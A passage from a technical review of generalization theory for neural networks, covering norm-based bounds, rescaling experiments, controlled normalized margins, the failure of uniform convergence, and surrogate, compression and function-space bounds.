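A quantity can predict generalization well without causing it, as Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate with the support vector machine. This linear classifier uses the shortest weight vector w for which y⟨w, x⟩ is at least 1 on every training example, where x is the input and y is its label, +1 or −1. The nearest training example then lies at a distance of 1/‖w‖ from the boundary between the classes, so the norm is 2 if that distance is 0.5 and 10 if it is 0.1. A large norm therefore indicates that the two classes lie close together in the training data.

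If a linear classifier can separate the data with a positive margin, the test error has an upper bound that rises with ‖w‖ and falls like 1/N. Multiplying w by 10 after training raises this bound without changing the test error. The norm could predict the error well when it results from training a support vector machine, but not after someone rescales w by hand.

Even without such interference, the norm is not always the relevant explanation for a low test error. When N is much larger than the number of input dimensions, a bound that counts dimensions is enough to explain the low error. That bound cannot explain it when the classifier works equally well with more and more dimensions, but the norm-based bound may. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that requiring measures to be causal could exclude some that work well in many situations. The rescaling argument therefore does not rule out norms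 as predictors within one training method, but it is a reason to doubt that the prediction carries over to another.

Rescaling the weights does change the gap in cross-entropy. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) trained two-layer networks on MNIST and then scaled up their weights. The test cross-entropy rose because the loss on misclassified images increased faster than the loss on correctly classified ones fell.

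This can mislead anyone who tests the bound with cross-entropy. Suppose a two-class network has a margin of 5 on every training example and on 95% of new examples, and a margin of −2 on the other 5%. Its gap in cross-entropy is 0.106. If all the scores double, and ρ with them, the network still makes the same predictions, but the gap rises to 0.201. An experimenter would find an exponent b of nearly 1, as the bound suggests, but only because cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

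### Growing the weights without changing the function

Normalization layers make it possible to change the norm throughout training. In a scale-invariant network, multiplying all the trainable weights by any positive number c doesn't change the output. Moving along the weight vector therefore doesn't change the output either, so the gradient is perpendicular to that vector. Multiplying the weights by c also divides the gradient by c.

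To turn weights that are c times longer by the same angle, a step must also be c times longer. Since the gradient is c times smaller, the learning rate has to be c² times larger. This is the idea behind the theorem of Zhang and Louis on matched runs that compute the same function at every step. If the ordinary run uses SGD with momentum and a constant learning rate η₀, the second run follows the schedule

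$$\tilde\eta_t=\eta_0\,\alpha^{-2t-1},\qquad \tilde w_t=\alpha^{-t}\,w_t$$

where t counts the updates, w is the weight vector, the tildes mark the second run, and α is a number below 1. The second run also needs a matching schedule for the weight decay. If α is 0.9999, which the theorem allows for common settings, the weights of the second network are about 22,000 times as long after 100,000 updates.

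The experiment used MNIST and a fully connected network with a normalization step after each hidden layer and a frozen output layer. With faster learning-rate growth, the path norm and several PAC-Bayesian measures rose by many orders of magnitude, while the test error barely changed. The result was the same with and without weight decay.

This rules out raw weight norms as a cause of the gap in such networks. It is weaker evidence against the bounds, because their proofs cover networks without normalization layers. Folding the batch-normalization factors into the weights, as Jiang and colleagues did, also cancels the artificial growth.

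The perpendicular gradient may also explain the drift under Adam. By Pythagoras' theorem, any step perpendicular to the weight vector lengthens that vector. SGD's steps become tiny once the network fits its data, because the gradient is then small. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so its steps can stay large and keep lengthening the weight vector.

For ordinary training runs, Zhang and Louis computed an instability score from the pairs of networks with nearly equal test errors described earlier. The score is the median difference between the natural logarithms of the measure in the two networks of a pair. A second score isolates the effect of training settings. It is the median for pairs with different settings minus the median for pairs that differ only in the random seed. The table gives the medians over three architectures and two datasets.

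| Measure | Instability score | Typical ratio at equal test error | Score after subtracting seed effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Inverse margin | 0.21 | 1.2 | 0.19 |
| Rebalanced sum of Frobenius norms | 0.65 | 1.9 | 0.90 |
| Length of the weight vector | 0.90 | 2.4 | 1.10 |
| Frobenius distance from initialization | 1.41 | 4.1 | 1.61 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 46.1 | 10²⁰ | 55.4 |
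| Product of spectral norms over margin | 65.3 | 10²⁸ | 73.8 |

Subtracting the seed effects does not lower the norms' scores, so their instability comes mainly from the training settings. Dividing the spectral product by the margin hardly makes it more stable. The rebalanced sum is far more stable than the product of the same layer norms, which fits the earlier explanation that small differences compound over many layers. As Zhang and Louis stress, a low score does not make a measure good, since the number of weights is perfectly stable but predicts poorly.

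The earlier defence, that a good measure should respond to the optimizer because the optimizer affects which function a network learns, also applies to this score. Two networks with the same test error may still misclassify different images, so the score, unlike the matched runs, does not fully isolate changes in the norm that leave the predictions the same.

### Setting the normalized margin directly

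The most direct test of the norms is by Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*. They set the normalized margin themselves instead of changing a training setting and measuring the result. Their method has three parts:

1. Rescale every input to the same length, which is 28 for a 784-pixel MNIST image.
2. Train with a squared loss whose target score is a chosen number for the correct class and 0 for the others. Reaching a loss of zero gives every training example a margin equal to that number.
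3. After each update, rescale every layer to a fixed Frobenius norm.

Farhang and colleagues first trained networks on 1,000 MNIST images without constraining the norms. As Bartlett and colleagues had found, the network trained on true labels had larger spectrally normalized margins than the one trained on random labels. They then constrained the norms and set the target margin to 100 for the random labels and 1 for the true labels. The network trained on random labels now had the larger normalized margins, although its test accuracy was 10%, compared with 81% for the network trained on true labels.

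This reversal is less conclusive than it looks because the experimenters chose a much lower target for the true labels. It shows that a network can memorize random labels with larger normalized margins than some network that generalizes, but larger margins could still be useful when the data stay the same.

A second experiment avoided this problem by using pairs of "twin" networks. Both twins learned the same 500 correctly labelled MNIST images, with the same target margin and the same norms, but one was also trained on 1,000 images with random labels. The twins had very similar normalized margins on the 500 shared images, yet test accuracy was 81% for the twin trained without random labels and 35% for the other. If both fitted all 500 images, their generalization gaps relative to those images were 19 and 65 percentage points. The norm-based bound computed from these images uses only the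 sample size N, the norms and the margins, so it is essentially the same for both networks, and no formula built from those quantities alone can predict both gaps.

Training sets don't usually include random mislabelled images, so Farhang and colleagues also made twins without them. They drew random weights until a network classified five MNIST digits correctly, then trained a second network to reproduce its outputs on those five images. With 1,000 pairs at each width, the average test accuracy of the two kinds of network differed clearly at some widths. The training method therefore affected generalization even when norms and margins were nearly identical.

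In ordinary training, however, test accuracy rose with the normalized margin. Farhang and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 1,000 MNIST images and varied either the size of the initial weights, the target margin without constraints on the norms, or the normalized margin itself. When they plotted accuracy against the target margin divided by the product of Frobenius norms, the curves from the three experiments nearly coincided. This is the strongest evidence that norms can influence the gap, because the experimenters set the normalized margin and kept N and the architecture fixed.

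The paper explains the effect with a Gaussian process model of very wide networks. In this model, a network's score on a new input is a useful signal plus random variation, and the ratio of the two is proportional to the normalized margin. Averaging the scores of m networks should then have the same effect as multiplying the normalized margin by √m. In the paper's experiments on telling even digits from odd ones, averages of many small-margin networks reached the test accuracy of single large-margin networks.

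The same model gives a reason to doubt the bound's exponent. As the normalized margin grows, the random variation disappears but the signal remains, and the signal can be wrong on some inputs. The gap should therefore level off, while the bound's complexity term keeps shrinking in proportion to 1/(normalized margin).

### An experiment that could separate them

A test of ρ/√N needs to vary the norms and N independently. Farhang and colleagues set the norms but kept N fixed within each experiment, while Nagarajan and Kolter varied N without controlling the norms.

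One suitable task is to separate two classes of CIFAR-5m, the large synthetic image set that Galanti and colleagues used, with convolutional networks without normalization layers. The grid could have training sets of 500, 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 images, four values of ρ (each double the previous one), two widths and two depths. Ten random seeds for each combination, each with a fresh training set, would make 640 networks, far fewer than in the two large studies. A test set of 100,000 images would measure an error of 0.5% to within about 0.02 percentage points.

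After every update, the experimenter rescales each layer so that the norm product equals its assigned value. The step size should be a fixed fraction of the layer's norm, since otherwise a small ρ would also make the steps larger relative to the weights. Every network trains towards the same target scores with the same optimizer and batch size, and stops at the same squared loss. The experimenter then measures the gap in ramp loss or error, which avoids the problem with cross-entropy.

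Some networks with a small ρ will probably fail to fit the larger training sets. Removing only those networks would link ρ and N again, so the experimenter should drop that value of ρ at every N. Larger training sets will also need more updates to reach the target loss. Training part of the grid for four times as long under the same constraints would show whether the number of updates matters by itself. To study the maximum training loss as well, the experimenter would compute it over the same number of training images at every N.

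The analysis estimates b and d separately for each width and depth, so that differences between architectures cannot produce a spurious trend.

| Result | Meaning for the bound |
|---|---|
| b near 1 and d near ½ in every architecture | the gap follows ρ/√N |
| b near 2 and d near 1 | the gap follows the optimistic rate ρ²/N |
| b clearly positive, with other values of b and d | the norms affect the gap, but the exponents are wrong |
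| b near 0 | the norms have no effect once N, architecture and training loss are equal |
| b negative | the bound ranks the networks backwards |

A simpler check, which doesn't require estimating exponents, is to double ρ and quadruple N. This leaves both ρ/√N and ρ²/N unchanged, so the gap should stay the same under either rate. The grid contains nine such pairs of neighbouring combinations for each architecture. If the gap were consistently smaller at the larger ρ and N, the extra data would be reducing it by more than the larger norm increased it, and both rates would be wrong.

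Repeating the grid with a second optimizer would show whether the result depends on the optimizer. If b were close to 1 with SGD but close to 0 with Adam, the norm would be useful for predicting the gap under SGD but would not explain it in general. Even if both optimizers gave the same result, it would apply only to ordinary training, because the twin networks of Farhang and colleagues already rule out a formula that holds for every network.

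## Is the fault in the norms or in uniform convergence?

Nagarajan and Kolter argue that sometimes no norm can fix bounds that rise with N, because the fault lies in uniform convergence, which requires training and test error to be close for every function in a class at once. They prove this for a linear classifier simple enough to work through by hand.

### A classifier that fails when the noise is reversed

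Each input has two parts, a signal and noise. The signal is 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√N. The noise consists of D Gaussian numbers, each with variance 32/D, that are independent of each other and of the label. D is much larger than N.

Training starts from zero weights and takes a single gradient step, which adds each training example's input multiplied by its label y. The signal weights become 2Nu, and the noise weights become the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. The table shows the score times the label, which is positive when the classifier is right. It assumes D = 1,000N, and random variation changes each row's value by about 1 in either direction.

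| Example | Contribution of the signal | Contribution of the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| New example | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

The weights contain a copy of each training example's noise, so that noise contributes its squared length, 32, to the output on that example. A new example's noise is almost perpendicular to every stored copy, so the signal determines the prediction and the test error is about 0.004%.

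Reversing the noise in every example of a training set S, while keeping the signals and labels, gives a new set S′. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so S′ is as probable as S. Yet the classifier trained on S misclassifies every example in S′.

A uniform bound may ignore a fraction δ of unlucky data sets, but it must ignore the same ones for every function. If it ignores 5% of all data sets, at least 90% remain together with their reversed partners. The bound must therefore cover a classifier that has a test error near 0 but an error of 1 on one of the remaining data sets. If the test error is at most ε, the bound must be at least 1 − ε.

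This holds even for the narrowest class, which contains only the classifiers that training produces from the remaining data sets, so restricting the class further by a norm or any other property of the weights does not help. Nagarajan and Kolter extend the argument to bounds that take a different value for each classifier, as norm-based bounds do.

The example also shows why a norm might grow with N. The weight vector has length about 6√N, mostly because of the memorized noise. With a margin of 36, the standard norm-based bound for linear predictors is about 1.9 at every N. Deleting the noise weights would leave a classifier with few weights, a low test error and a non-vacuous bound, but the theorem implies that no uniform bound of this kind can extend to the original classifier.

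### Two spheres

Nagarajan and Kolter then looked for the same failure in a ReLU network. Their data lie on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and the network classifies points by which sphere they are on. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on between 4,096 and 65,536 examples, using SGD with batches of 64 and the same stopping rule as in their MNIST experiments.

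The test error fell like N^(−0.5). The bad data set consists of every training point moved to the nearest point on the other sphere, with its label switched. Since the points are spread evenly over both spheres, this set is again as probable as the original. The network misclassified all of it at every training set size.

Plots of the decision boundary show that this happens because the boundary bends away from a training point, far enough to put the nearest point of the other sphere on the wrong side. Around a random new point, it mostly runs between the spheres. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD generally finds functions like this, which are simple on a large scale but have many tiny distortions around the training data.

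### What the theorem leaves open

In these examples, the error on the sample is far above the test error, which a generalization guarantee doesn't need to rule out. The theorem might therefore not apply to a bound that only limits how far the test error can exceed the training error.

Existing proofs rarely bound how far test error exceeds training error without also bounding the reverse. Rademacher complexity stays the same if every random sign flips, so it bounds the difference in both directions. Nagarajan and Kolter show that even PAC-Bayesian bounds, which usually limit only one direction, are nearly vacuous in their examples.

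The theorem also leaves open whether uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularization such as weight decay, which Galanti and colleagues used in the experiments where the norm product hardly grew with N. In the linear example, the number of noise dimensions has to grow with N, so the learning problem changes with the training set size. The spheres example keeps the dimension fixed, but its task is artificial. The theorem therefore shows that uniform convergence can fail for a classifier that generalizes well, but it does not show that this happens for networks trained on photographs.

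### Bounding a simpler classifier instead

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that the learned classifier h may belong to no class with a useful uniform bound. They apply uniform convergence to a surrogate Q, a classifier close to h that retains less of the training data's detail. On average over training sets, the gap of h is the sum of three terms:

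$$[\text{test}(h)-\text{test}(Q)]+[\text{test}(Q)-\text{train}(Q)]+[\text{train}(Q)-\text{train}(h)]$$

Only the middle term needs uniform convergence, and only for the class of surrogates.

Their version of the reversed-noise problem uses strings of bits. The classifier labels every string correctly except the exact opposites of its training strings, so it almost never errs on new data. The surrogate replaces the first k bits of each training string with random bits and averages over the replacements. With strings of 100 bits, 1,000 training examples and k = 20, this reduces the expected error on the opposites from 1 to about one in a million. The resulting bound on the original classifier's expected gap is about 0.014.

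They also treat linear regression with more weights than examples, where the solution of smallest norm fits even the noise in the labels. Here the surrogate is the solution that training would have found if the labels had no noise. Its uniform bound shrinks to zero as N grows, provided the variance of the inputs is spread suitably over many directions. (An earlier version of the paper claimed this under slightly weaker conditions, until Alexander Tsigler pointed out an error.)

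Even on this defence, uniform convergence explains only part of the original solution's performance. It explains why the surrogate does well on new data, but a separate calculation is needed to show that fitting the noise does little harm. In the regression example, the original solution's gap tends to the variance of the label noise, and all of it comes from the third term. Negrea and colleagues also warn that a badly chosen surrogate makes the formula a tautology. If Q is independent of the training data, the third term is the original gap. For photographs, it is unclear what the noise-free labels would be.

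### Counting only the functions that fit

In a second reply, *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) keeps the norms but considers only predictors with zero training loss. This avoids the reversed-noise argument, because the classifier trained on S does not fit S′ and so is excluded from the class when S′ is the sample.

They study linear regression with Gaussian inputs, noisy labels and at least as many weights as examples. Let T be the average squared length of an input. With high probability, every weight vector w that has a norm of at most B and fits the training data exactly satisfies

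$$\text{test loss}(w)\;\le\;(1+\eta)\,\frac{B^2\,T}{N}$$

where η shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/4). This is the optimistic rate ρ²/N of Srebro and colleagues, but with a leading constant that tends to 1. The constant matters because the best achievable test loss here is the noise variance, and a bound ten times too large could never show that a predictor gets close to it.

The norm must grow with N in this setting, since fitting more noisy labels takes larger weights. Suppose the noise variance is 1, the true weight vector has length 1, and T is about 100, nearly all of it spread over very many weak directions. Ignoring the small corrections, the smallest norm that fits the data is at most about 11 for 10,000 examples and 101 for a million. Yet the bound falls from 1.21 to 1.02. So a growing norm need not make a norm-based bound useless, as long as the bound combines the norm with N in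 the right way.

The result is also more informative about norms than the surrogate argument, because it covers every low-norm solution that fits the data, not just the one with the smallest norm. But the proof depends on Gaussian inputs. Koehler and colleagues see no reason why a similar guarantee should not hold much more broadly, though they have not proved one. The result also applies to linear predictors, which have no layer norms to multiply together.

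### Why no measure is tight everywhere

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit that does not depend on uniform convergence and applies to any bound computed only from the training set, the learned function and the function class.

The argument uses an algorithm that picks, among all functions that fit the training data, the one with the smallest C, where C is any complexity measure that gives a valid bound. The true labelling function also fits the data, so its C is at least as large as that of the chosen function. In an overparameterized setting, no algorithm can learn every possible labelling from N examples, so for some data sources the chosen function has a high test error. Because the bound is valid, the chosen function's C must then be high, and so must the C of the true function, although that function makes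 no errors. For those sources, the bound is therefore far too large for any algorithm that finds the true function.

In the quantitative version, if the VC dimension is at least 2N, every estimate of the test error is off by about 1/8 or more for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and data source.

Information about the training algorithm helps only partly. Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns certain rich families of functions well, no bound for it is tight for every data source. One such family is the parity functions, which indicate whether a chosen subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. For an algorithm that learns these well, the estimate is off by at least 1/4 for some sources. A tight bound for such an algorithm therefore also needs assumptions about the data. A bound for an algorithm that returns the same function whatever its training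 set needs no such assumptions, because the training error is already a good estimate of the test error.

They think the theorem covers bounds based on spectral, Frobenius and path norms, but acknowledge that others may disagree. If the gap in error always equalled a fixed multiple of ρ/√N, you could calculate the test error from the training error and the norms, which the theorem rules out. So such a law can hold only for particular training algorithms or kinds of data.

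### A bound on functions instead of weights

The function-space bound of Valle-Pérez and Louis does include an assumption about the data, expressed as a preference for some functions over others. The bound is roughly ln(1/P)/N, where P is the probability that a random network fits the training labels and N is the number of training examples. If P is e^(−1,000) and N is 10,000, the bound on the error is about 0.1.

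Valle-Pérez and Louis tested the bound in over 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five image datasets. It was non-vacuous and tracked the differences between architectures and datasets well, including the effect of different pooling methods (ways of summarizing neighbouring pixels). It also estimated the exponent of the learning curve well. They proved that if the learning curve follows a power law, the bound is optimal up to a constant factor for large N.

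Zhang and Louis found that the bound correctly ranked two-class versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 and reproduced the trends in their slopes. The PAC-Bayesian measure based on the length of the weight vector had failed this test.

The bound cannot account for the optimizer or the width of the network. It also limits the average error of a random function that fits the data, not the error of the particular network in use. Zhang and Louis concede that the bound may mainly measure the performance of the Gaussian process they use to estimate P. The bound also leaves out feature learning, in which training changes how a network represents its inputs. It is good evidence that much of the gap on these datasets depends on the architecture and the data, but it cannot explain why two optimizers give different gaps.

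### Short descriptions

Compression bounds also start from a preference among functions. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the general form. Assign every function h in a countable class a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h then satisfies

$$\text{test error}(h)\;\le\;\text{training error}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

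If the prior gives more weight to functions with short descriptions, ln(1/P) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C for a network that compresses to C bits. With 50,000 training examples and 95% confidence, the test error of a network that fits in 100 bytes is at most 7.6 points above its training error. The earlier calculation, which stored all the weights of the small Inception network at full precision, limited this gap only to about 19, or 1,900 points. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues that bounds the CIFAR-10 error of a compressed network with millions of weights at 16.6%.

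Zhang and Louis found that the compressed network's training error made up most of the value of such bounds. This error was large and grew with N until it was close to the compressed network's test error, while the complexity term before division by N stayed almost constant on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They conclude that the bound may reflect the quality of the compression more than the reason the original network generalizes.

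The guarantee still holds for the compressed network, but the criticism weakens the bound as an explanation because the original network typically has almost no training error.

### Surrogates that can be measured

Bazinet and colleagues transfer a guarantee from one network to another. They train a surrogate that has a tight bound, then measure how often it disagrees with the original network on held-out, unlabelled images. The original network's test error is at most the surrogate's test error plus the disagreement rate, with a margin for sampling error. The table shows their results at 99% confidence.

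| Bound on the original network's error | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-based | 3.1 × 10⁸ % | 3.8 × 10²¹ % |
| Surrogate trained on a random part of the data | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Compressed surrogate | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| PAC-Bayesian surrogate | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Measured test error, for comparison | 0.5% | 5.8% |

The norm-based row uses the bound of Galanti and colleagues, who obtained a value near 1 on MNIST with squared loss and strong weight decay. In this table, the value is about three million. The networks differ, but Bazinet and colleagues attribute the larger value to the growth of the weights under cross-entropy.

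The best surrogate is a network trained on a random part of the data, with the remaining examples used as a test set. This gives a strong guarantee without any measure of complexity, but little insight into why either network generalizes. Gastpar and colleagues make the same objection to validation sets, which measure performance after training but don't predict how an algorithm will behave under other conditions.

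### A complexity for each network

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, try to explain the gap with a bound that gives every trained network its own complexity. They call this complexity the Riemannian dimension. Under favourable conditions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound for a fully connected network is

$$\text{gap}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^{L}(d_l+d_{l-1})\,r_l}$$

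where d_l is the width of layer l and r_l is the effective number of directions that the inputs to that layer occupy. A wide layer adds little if its inputs vary in only a few directions. In a network with 4,096 units per layer trained on MNIST, the inputs to the later layers occupied between 12 and 59 directions. Norm products still enter the calculation of r_l, but they have little effect when a few directions dominate.

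For residual networks on CIFAR-10, going from 20 to 110 layers reduced the Riemannian dimension from 8.8 million to 2.6 million, and the gap in error fell from 7.5 to 5.8 points. Across the six depths tested, the measure ordered 13 of the 15 pairs correctly. This is a clear improvement on the spectral bound, which almost always ranked networks of different depths in the wrong order in Jiang and colleagues' experiment.

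The results for width are much weaker evidence. As the MNIST networks became wider, the Riemannian dimension fell steadily, while the gap varied between 1.6 and 2.2 points without a trend. The Riemannian dimension orders 11 of the 21 pairs correctly and the spectral bound orders 13, but the differences in the gap are so small that neither count means much.

The bound is also still vacuous. With 50,000 training images, a dimension of 2.6 million gives a value of about 7 even without the constants. To compute the bound from the training data alone, Li and Xu must assume that the training examples reveal the directions that new inputs will occupy. They leave open the question of when ordinary networks satisfy this condition.

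### Was the theory devastated or sufficient all along?

Some readers think the 2019 results showed that generalization bounds can't explain deep learning. In their view, norm-based bounds were the remaining approach after the random-label experiments, and the 2019 results ruled them out.

Wilson holds almost the opposite view, that theory from before deep learning already explains how large networks generalize. Flexibility does no harm if the model is also biased toward simple solutions. For instance, a degree-150 polynomial whose coefficients are penalized more for higher powers of x fits simple data with a simple curve, but it can also fit pure noise. Its ability to fit noise is therefore a poor guide to how it fits structured data.

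The two sides partly agree. Wilson also rejects Rademacher complexity and VC dimension as explanations, because both penalize a class for containing functions that could fit noise. The case for the older theory rests on PAC-Bayesian and compression bounds, which weight the functions in a class instead of excluding some of them. Wilson also plays down the optimizer, citing experiments in which weights were guessed at random until the loss was low, and the resulting networks generalized competitively. If the optimizer matters little, it is a less serious problem that the function-space bound doesn't account for it.

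The pessimistic verdict is too strong, because Koehler and colleagues derived a tight norm-based bound from uniform convergence after the theorem appeared. Wilson's argument is convincing against the claim that overparameterized models must overfit, but less convincing as an account of particular networks. In the linear example, a compression bound could guarantee low error for the classifier with its noise weights removed. Extending that guarantee to the trained classifier requires showing that the noise weights rarely change its predictions on new inputs. Bazinet and colleagues' method can check this by comparing the two classifiers on new data, but it does not explain why they agree.
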